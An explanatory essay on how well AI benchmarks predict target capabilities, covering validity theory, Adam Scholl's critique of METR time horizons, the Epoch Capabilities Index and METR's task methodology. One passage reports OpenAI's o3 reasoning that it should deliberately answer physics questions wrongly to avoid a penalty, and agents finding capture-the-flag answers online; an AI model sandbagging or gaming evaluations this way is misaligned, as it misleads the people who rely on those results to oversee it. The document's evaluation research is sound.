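# How well AI benchmark tasks represent the capabilities they are used to predict

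## Benchmarks as stand-ins for capabilities

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so researchers can compare different systems on a common scale. Older benchmarks consist mostly of questions with known answers. In an agentic benchmark, the system takes many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and is scored on the final outcome.

Developers, governments and forecasters treat benchmark scores as evidence of whether AI systems could automate AI research, help someone cause a catastrophe, or take power from humans. These abilities are far broader than any task in the benchmarks. The ability a benchmark is used to predict is called its target capability. Critics such as Adam Scholl argue that tasks simple enough to score automatically leave out most of what makes these target capabilities hard.

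### How an agentic benchmark is built

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) divides an agentic test into a task, an environment, a set of tools and a check on the outcome. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the task might be a request to change an airline booking. The environment contains a simulated customer and the airline's ticketing rules, the tools let the agent look up and change bookings, and a program compares the result with the correct one.

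A benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions, so the same model can score differently with a different harness. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%. Some benchmark designers also collect a human baseline by giving the same tasks to people of known skill, so that readers can tell whether a score of 40% is better or worse than an apprentice would manage.

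### Why test a stand-in

Driving licences also depend on a stand-in. A licensing authority wants to know whether a person will crash, but crashes are dangerous and rare, and records of them build up slowly, so it tests something else first. In the United Kingdom, the theory test has included a hazard perception part since November 2002. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, from the British transport research company TRL, describes how candidates watch video filmed from a driver's viewpoint and press a button as early as they can when a hazard begins to develop. They also have to pass a drive with an examiner.

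The problem is worse with AI because nobody can let a model attack a power grid to find out whether it could, a research project may take months, and no AI system has ever taken over a country. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer can turn such a risk into something testable. The developer starts with a risk model that names an attacker, a means of harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then derives proxy tasks from the risk model. In this example they are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Finally, the developer chooses how to run the tasks. The model may work alone or under human oversight, or the developer may measure uplift,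 which is how much more people achieve with AI help than without it. The resulting claim about test performance can stand in for a claim about the world only if the tasks and conditions represent the real ones.

Governments also rely on benchmark results. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

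### Construct, external and predictive validity

For over a century, psychologists have tested abilities they cannot observe directly, and their terms also apply to AI benchmarks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A driving theory test written in convoluted English has lower construct validity because it partly measures reading ability. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test's own tasks and conditions. For example, a candidate who keeps to the speed limit beside an examiner may not do so when driving alone. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast a later or separate outcome, so establishing it requires data on that outcome.

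Researchers have tested whether driving test results predict crashes. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) covered 20,822 newly licensed young drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.65). For drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice, the figure was 1.83. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that drivers in Queensland who failed that state's test were 25% more likely to crash while moving in the following year, after controlling for age, sex and how much they drove. These links are real but modest. They may justify testing everyone, but they are far too weak to predict which individual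 drivers will crash.

Validity is a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, so the same score can support one conclusion and not another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score can reliably predict an outcome even when nobody agrees on what ability it measures.

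### Has it, lacks it, will gain it

People draw three kinds of conclusions from benchmark scores: that a model has an ability, that it lacks one, and that it will gain one by a certain date. Each conclusion relies on different assumptions.

We can conclude that a model has an ability only if its successes are genuine. Zhu and colleagues require that a pass mean the agent really did the task, and that only an agent with the ability be able to do it. The airline part of τ-bench did not meet these conditions. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model passed 35%. Kirgis and colleagues list other shortcuts, including agents that found the answers to capture-the-flag exercises in online blogs. Even genuine successes are not enough if the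 tasks are easier than the target capability.

Easy tasks are more useful for showing that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Someone who cannot spot a hazard on video with nothing else to do probably would not spot it in traffic while steering. The argument requires that the proxy tasks are necessary steps towards the target capability and no harder than it, and that the model has done its best. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists the conditions. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm with the system, must be about as good at finding them as real users and the AI itself. Failure on the proxy tasks must rule those ways out. The model must fail even after developers have trained it specifically on the tasks, and that training must reliably draw out what it can do. The model must also keep failing for as long as it is in use.

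These conditions are hard to meet. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not be able to foresee novel kinds of cyberattack, and they fall back on monitoring after release. Low scores can also have causes other than a lack of capability. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and cybersecurity agents kept improving as they were allowed to read and write orders of magnitude more text. A failure may therefore only mean that the test stopped early. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty.

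Forecasting a capability from benchmark scores requires further assumptions. The trend in scores has to continue, some score has to correspond to the target capability, and that correspondence has to hold at levels no model has yet reached. A driving instructor who sees a learner's mistakes fall every week can guess when she will pass the road test. To guess when she will be a safe driver, he also needs to know how passing the test relates to driving safely. The best-known series for AI forecasts is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans take, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds half the time. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that once many developers work to improve on the same benchmark, their techniques become suited to that benchmark in particular.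 Scores may then rise faster than the underlying ability.

### What 445 benchmarks contain

That warning comes from a systematic review of how language-model benchmarks are made. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then recorded how each paper defined the ability being tested, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and what it claimed.

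Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the tasks in another 27.0%. The reviewers illustrate the problem with this using the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on it would not predict the model's performance with larger numbers. To score answers, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and about a third had a human baseline.

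Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the tasks resembled real coding counted as evidence. One limitation of the review is that two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Another is that it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than it describes the tests developers use to make safety decisions.

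### Agent benchmarks and real occupations

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 agentic benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. Human annotators who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

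The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet it accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples; legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%. Among skills, benchmarks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers", which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each job by the skill's importance in it. Very few tasks involve interacting with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, because benchmark builders favour fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and check the result automatically.

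How much a surplus of programming tasks matters depends on the capability being predicted. It does little harm to forecasts about automating AI research, since programming is a large part of that work. It is a bigger problem for forecasts about AI taking power, which would presumably involve a good deal of managing and persuading.

Coverage is a smaller problem than representativeness. Wang and colleagues define a task's representativeness as the degree to which it keeps the scope, context and complexity of a kind of work, and they distinguish this from its relevance to that work. A benchmark can be relevant to law and still contain only the well-defined parts of a lawyer's work. In their sample, 27.0% of tasks needed a single skill, and only 8.5% drew on more than three fields of work. Their measure of complexity counts steps but leaves out how much the steps depend on one another and how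 much the situation changes along the way, because neither can be judged reliably from task descriptions. Those features may well be what makes long projects hard.

### Validating a test by its links

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that validating a benchmark requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. On this view, a benchmark is valid when its scores correlate with other measurements as the map predicts. Making its tasks look more like real-world ones does not by itself validate it.

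Freiesleben uses reasoning as his worked example. A researcher first maps how reasoning relates to specific tasks and other abilities, borrowing from the psychology of human intelligence. On this map, reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism, and it should correlate with good working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task, checking that independent tests of the same task agree and that scores predict any outcome they are used as a proxy for. Next, the researcher combines the results into a reasoning score and checks across many models whether the expected correlations appear. If they do not, either the benchmarks or the map must change. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, though he grants that a map of human abilities may not fit language models.

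Freiesleben defends the network view against two rival views. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and cause the scores, which is very hard to show for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports a given use of the scores, which Freiesleben thinks leaves the ability itself too vague. Borsboom objects that the network's correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce correlations, so their absence would still count against a test.

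Evidence from driving tests suggests that a less realistic test can be the better predictor. The US National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), which tracked teenagers with a phone app, concluded that hazard perception predicts risky driving better than the individual errors an examiner records, even though a road test looks far more like driving than pressing a button at a video does. This may be because novices drive more carefully when an examiner is present. The result is tentative, since only one section of the hazard test predicted risk and the app measured driving behaviour, not crashes.

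Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so a new one can agree with an old one and both can be wrong, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out. The paper proposes comparing whole groups of benchmarks that are said to measure similar things. This helps with the quirks of a single test, but it cannot expose a fault that the whole group shares, and many agentic benchmarks use short, automatically checked tasks. Finding a shared fault requires comparing the benchmarks with an outcome from outside the group. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, adds that this outcome should be one that a general measure of model capability does not already predict. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real-world results they are supposed to represent.

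## The argument that benchmark tasks are too simple to forecast transformative abilities

Forecasts of an AI takeover or fully automated AI research rest on the assumption that progress on benchmark tasks is evidence of progress towards these much larger abilities. In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Adam Scholl (2025) argues that this evidence is very weak.

Scholl's main target is METR's 50% time horizon, the main input to the AI 2027 forecast. METR has suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough for AI to automate much of AI research, and that a one-month horizon might be enough for it to do catastrophic harm to society. He doubts that anyone can extrapolate the trend that far.

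### The premises

The essay is informal, but its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Tasks can be difficult in many different ways, and no single quantity, such as the time a person needs, captures them all.
2. The benchmark tasks are mostly very simple, and none of them requires a new idea.
3. Benchmarkable problems, meaning those that someone can specify precisely and check automatically, tend to be easier than other problems.
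4. Developers can train models on whatever they can check, so models do unusually well on benchmarkable problems.
5. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate what AI systems can do.
6. Progress on benchmarks is therefore poor evidence about when AI systems will be able to conquer humanity or make transformative discoveries.

Scholl argues that difficulty is not one quantity. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to traverse the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico would be hard because of the physical work, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine would be hard for different reasons. As a sanity check, Scholl suggests that a good measure of agency ought to help describe how people differ, since people are the only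 decent agents we know. But he cannot think of any sense in which Isaac Newton or James Watt had a long "time horizon".

This premise matters more for some forecasts than for others. To predict performance on longer software tasks, METR only has to assume that longer software tasks are generally harder for models. Putting software tasks and the conquest of humanity on the same scale requires much stronger assumptions.

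The tasks behind the time horizon range from completing a single word of code to turning GPT-2, an early language model, into a chatbot. Scholl thinks they do not even represent software engineering, which includes everything from making a webpage to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benchmark tasks are simple in the sense that people already know what a solution looks like and roughly how to reach one, even though some take a skilled person several hours.

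The third premise follows from the fact that writing an automatic check requires knowing in advance exactly what would count as a solution. A solution that people can describe that precisely is probably close to what they already know. The larger the leap a problem requires, the harder it is to write the check beforehand. Scholl presents this as a tendency with many exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. He suspects that those problems are famous partly because they are so easy to state and check, which helps them get onto well-known lists and attract prizes.

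He gives no data for the tendency, and it clearly fails for everyday tasks. For example, no program can check whether a wedding toast is good, but writing a decent one is easy. The premise is more plausible for hard problems, which are the ones that matter here.

Scholl's claim about training goes further than the warning from Bean and colleagues that developers' techniques come to suit a particular benchmark. A new, secret benchmark would solve that problem, but it would not remove the bias Scholl describes, because models would still have had far more practice on checkable tasks in general than on other kinds. Scholl presumes that AI companies pay for better benchmarks and invent their own because they can use them as training targets.

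The last two steps are separate claims, because scores could overstate current ability by a constant amount and still be an excellent guide to how fast it is growing. To argue that they are a poor guide to timing as well, Scholl compares them to Paleolithic canoeing records. People learned to build canoes before spaceships, but nobody could have used those records to predict when humans would reach the moon.

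He admits that he does not know which skills current AI lacks. He also accepts that a measure can be useful even if it does not capture anything fundamental. Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, seems to have little to do with most of what we use intelligence for, but it correlates with other abilities well enough to be useful. Time horizons might be useful in the same way, though he thinks the case for this is weak.

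### What failure at simple tasks shows

Scholl does think benchmarks can show what AI systems cannot yet do. If models often fail because they cannot control a computer cursor, he thinks it is reasonable to guess that they are not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same.

One commenter questioned whether simple abilities have to come first in AI. People took millennia to get from cave painting to modern images, but AI systems very quickly went from crude pictures to outdoing most people, while their memory and ability to learn remained poor. Scholl's own essay opens with the observation that models can predict protein structures but still struggle with cursors.

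A system that cannot operate a computer cannot run machine-learning experiments on one, but it might still find a new proof. Scholl's argument implies that passing the simple tasks is not very informative either.

### Three grades of problem

In a footnote, Scholl ranks problems by how impressed he would be if an AI system solved them. The ranking uses two kinds of rule, both known in advance. A solution criterion determines whether a problem has been solved, and a progress criterion determines whether an attempt is getting closer to a solution.

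He would be least impressed if both were known. For example, suppose an engineer has to make a program run in under one second without changing its output. A computer can check that the output is the same and time each attempt. If one version takes nine seconds and the next takes six, the engineer knows the change helped. A developer can also train a model directly on this task by rewarding it for every second it saves.

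He would be more impressed by success on a problem where only the solution criterion is known. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an example. If someone writes a complete proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. But no known rule measures how close an unfinished attempt is, and an approach that looks promising for a decade may lead nowhere. Developers can still reward a model for complete proofs of easier theorems and hope that the skill carries over. AI results on open mathematical problems are mostly evidence about this grade of problem.

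Scholl would be most impressed by a solution if neither criterion were known. His examples are the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and many open problems in physics. Researchers do not agree on what would prove alignment solved, since a system could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Shannon's work probably belongs in this category too, because nobody could have written a test for a correct theory of information before he defined it mathematically.

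The target capabilities fall at different points on this scale, and some span a range of it. Much of AI research has both criteria. For example, a researcher trying to reduce a model's errors on a fixed dataset can measure the error after every change. But choosing which question to study usually has neither. Someone attacking a computer network knows when they have obtained the file they wanted, and can often tell when they are getting closer. A group trying to take over a country would probably recognise success, but would have much more trouble telling whether a particular alliance had brought it nearer.

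The scale doesn't account for how hard it is to check a solution. A vaccine trial has a clear solution criterion, but it takes months or years and thousands of volunteers, so nobody can run it a million times to train a model. Seizing power is an extreme case of the same problem. Scholl's argument about training therefore applies to more problems than the scale alone suggests, because models also get little practice on problems that have clear criteria but are slow, expensive or dangerous to check.

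### Replies from the discussion

One commenter on the essay rejected its sanity check about Newton and Watt. The commenter argued that working memory features prominently in research on human intelligence because it limits a great deal of human thinking. Among aliens with vastly larger working memories, differences in memory might hardly matter, because something else would limit their thinking. AI models may also have bottlenecks that people do not share, in which case a measure could be useless for comparing people and still work well for comparing models. Scholl agreed that AI minds might be very different, but replied that we have little idea how, so humans remain our main source of evidence about agents.

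The commenter is right that failing this check does not rule out the time horizon. But different bottlenecks are also a problem for METR, because it orders its tasks by how long they take people. The less AI models resemble people, the less reason there is to expect human working time to track how hard a task is for a model.

Another commenter compared the time horizon to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as developers train larger models on more data. Nobody has a robust argument from first principles for why fewer errors should go along with better performance on such a wide range of other tasks, but they do, and people use the relationship to make predictions. Scholl answered that scaling laws have more evidence behind them than horizon trends, and that it is unclear what even scaling laws imply about the arrival of transformative AI.

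A trend can predict an outcome without a theory. Researchers know that text prediction is linked to other abilities because they have measured both in many models. But they have no such measurements for conquering humanity, and very few for major discoveries. Without a theory or enough data on these outcomes, they can only assume that the link holds.

The same commenter distinguished the level of performance from its trend. Models might be much worse at realistic tasks than at benchmark tasks and still be improving equally fast at both. METR found similar trends on its messier and tidier tasks, which supports this, though another commenter objected that none of METR's tasks are very messy. Others pointed to METR's later work, which found exponential growth in other fields too, but at varying rates. If the rates on benchmark and realistic tasks are equal, a forecaster can correct for the fixed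 gap, so Scholl is right about the level of performance but wrong about forecasting.

A further comment gives an argument that does not depend on whether benchmark tasks resemble transformative ones. AI systems that can do longer coding tasks let researchers run more experiments, which may reveal whatever is still missing. This argument fails only if the systems don't help choose experiments and researchers run out of computing power before the extra experiments reveal what is missing. The commenter found both conditions fairly easy to believe. A respondent accepted that AI could speed up research by freeing researchers' time, but added that nobody knows how much difference this would make.

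This is a serious problem for Scholl's argument as it applies to AI research. Setting up and running experiments is fairly routine work, and much of it is checkable, so benchmarks may represent it reasonably well. A forecaster who relies on these benchmarks still has to estimate how much faster research goes once the routine parts take little effort, which benchmark scores do not measure.

A former METR worker wrote that the organisation is well aware of these problems and includes many caveats in its publications. Another participant agreed but said the criticism still applies to the tasks.

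### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one general ability governed performance on every kind of task, much of Scholl's argument would fail, because it would not matter that benchmark tasks look nothing like scientific discovery. Similarly, it does not matter much that Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, look nothing like a job. The best-known evidence for such an ability comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines each model's benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

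One commenter on Scholl's essay proposed something similar, which was to treat AI systems and puzzles as opponents and give them ratings like those of chess players. A system that solves a puzzle beats it, and its rating rises more if the puzzle has beaten strong systems. The ECI does this with whole benchmarks in place of single puzzles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score they expect a model to get on a benchmark is

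expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability (its ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

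Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, much as examiners might compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat two of the exams, their results show which was harder, and the examiners can then compare pupils who never sat the same one. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks.

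Ho and colleagues found that a formula giving each model a single capability number fits benchmark scores well. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. They then tested whether the capability number could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models, and on the rest it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. Epoch AI has also calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models they share. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields as for benchmarks from the same field.

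### What the factor analysis found

A single number can fit benchmark scores well and still miss a second ability that might exist. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for one using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores using the models with the most similar results.

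The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks had similar positive weights in it, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest were consistent with noise. Models ranked high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

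Other analyses differ on how many abilities there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models on ten benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such differences partly to how the researchers chose their tests. Factor analysis can find only abilities that the tests draw on, and it can separate two abilities only if some models are better at one and some at the other.

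Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores rise together. Epoch thinks benchmark scores would look much the same either way. It treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

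Krakauer (2026) makes a related point about the term "general intelligence" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In psychology, the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many there are, so a model could be good at many things without having general intelligence in this sense.

### Why the correlations do not settle the matter

Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models have more computing power and better training of many kinds, so they beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among children aged three to fifteen because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Comparing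 models of similar age is more informative, but there are fewer of them and they differ less.

One measure of software skill can fail to predict another. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real programs, but when Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. This may be due to chance, since they had few models to work with. Still, we would not expect this result if a strong general ability made the choice of benchmark unimportant.

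The larger problem is that nearly all the evidence for a general ability comes from tasks with a known criterion for a correct solution. Epoch AI even had to leave out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on which of two models built the better website, because the ECI's formula requires a score between 0 and 1. If developers train models on many kinds of checkable tasks, scores on those tasks will rise together, and the first component will partly measure how much of this training each model has had. We would then see strong correlations across mathematics, coding and science questions, but we could not infer from them how well the models handle problems without such a criterion.

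The history of the index fits this explanation but does not prove it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with answers that a program can check. The ECI would have risen whether this training improved general ability, speeding up progress on open-ended work by the same amount, or mostly improved performance on checkable problems.

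Even if one general ability does extend to open-ended work, a forecaster would still have to know how much of it the work requires. In the ECI's formula, a task such as inventing a new field of science would have its own difficulty and slope, but Epoch can estimate those only for benchmarks on which some models score well above zero and below 100%. If every model fails, a difficulty of 180 fits the data about as well as a difficulty of 250, and at 14 points a year the two are five years apart. Ho and colleagues already have this problem with their newest and hardest benchmarks. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models have done well on them.

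Better evidence would come from testing models on something unlike their training. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure it has not leaked into the training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot easily tell what is unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

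Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and reported that they struggle. Low scores alone are not evidence against a general ability, since the game may simply be hard. Comparing models released around the same time would be more informative, because it would show whether those with a higher Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score do better at the game.

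### From a gap to a delay

Ho and colleagues extended the trend in capability to October 2028 and converted the result into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Seventeen weeks is well past the one month that METR associated with catastrophic harm. But this horizon is for tasks like METR's. If models are worse at open-ended work, they will reach a one-month horizon on it later, and the delay will depend on the size of the gap and how fast open-ended ability grows.

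Suppose a model can do benchmark tasks that take a person 16 hours, but only open-ended tasks that take a person half an hour. Its time horizon is then 32 times shorter on open-ended tasks, a gap of five doublings. Suppose also that the horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

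If open-ended ability also doubles every four months, it takes five doublings, or 20 months, to reach today's benchmark level. The delay then stays at 20 months, so a forecaster who knows the gap can add 20 months to each date predicted from benchmarks.

If open-ended ability doubles only every eight months, it takes 5 × 8 = 40 months to reach today's benchmark level. In that time, the benchmark horizon doubles ten times, so the gap grows from 32-fold to 1,024-fold. The delay also grows, from 40 months for today's benchmark level to 80 months for the level that benchmarks will reach 40 months from now.

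| Months from now | Benchmark tasks | Open-ended tasks, doubling every 4 months | Open-ended tasks, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 20 | 512 hours | 16 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 40 | 16,384 hours | 512 hours | 16 hours |

With the same numbers, the imaginary model's successors would reach METR's threshold of one month, or about 160 working hours, in about 13 months on benchmark tasks. On open-ended tasks, they would take about 33 months if open-ended ability grows as fast as benchmark ability, and about 67 months if it grows half as fast.

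An error in the growth rate therefore affects the forecast far more than an error in the gap between benchmark scores and open-ended ability. If the gap were really 64-fold and the rates were equal, the forecast would be off by four months, but if the estimated gap were right and open-ended ability doubled half as often as expected, it would be off by almost three years. Open-ended ability could also grow faster than benchmark scores, which would close the gap, for example if developers removed a bottleneck.

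Comparing the rates requires testing successive models on open-ended work. Epoch publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, but they cannot show whether one field is progressing faster than another, because the method scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

The calculation also assumes that open-ended ability keeps doubling steadily and so will eventually reach any target. This fails in Scholl's canoe example, because a canoe that doubled in speed every generation would still never reach the moon. Similarly, if transformative work needs something that current training does not improve at all, no delay would be long enough.

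## METR's time-horizon tasks

To use a benchmark trend to forecast how well models will do open-ended work, a forecaster needs to know how much worse models are at that work than at the benchmark tasks, and whether they are improving at it as fast. METR has looked for both figures by comparing tidy tasks with messier ones, contractors it hired with its own engineers, and software with other fields. In November 2026 it reported how models did on work that people have to judge.

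### The tasks and their human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, using 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 of the tasks for this study because it needed them to measure models from before 2023. These "software atomic actions" (SWAA) take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining 7 come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

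In one three-second task, the model has to pick the shell script (a list of commands for the computer) from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". A 56-minute task provides examples of the same data in two formats. The model has to work out the conversion rules and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task starts with a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The model has to rewrite it for a graphics processor, aiming to make it 30 times faster without changing what it does. This task has both a solution criterion and a progress criterion, because the model can time each version as it works.

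A program scores every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, which makes them fair to both people and AI systems. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

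To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

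### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set a pass mark based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

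probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to complete it, whereas Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it. A time horizon is therefore much easier to understand than an index score of 150, but it measures ability well only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

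Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon h of two hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. It should succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the task length t at which the formula gives 0.8, which happens when β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.3 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

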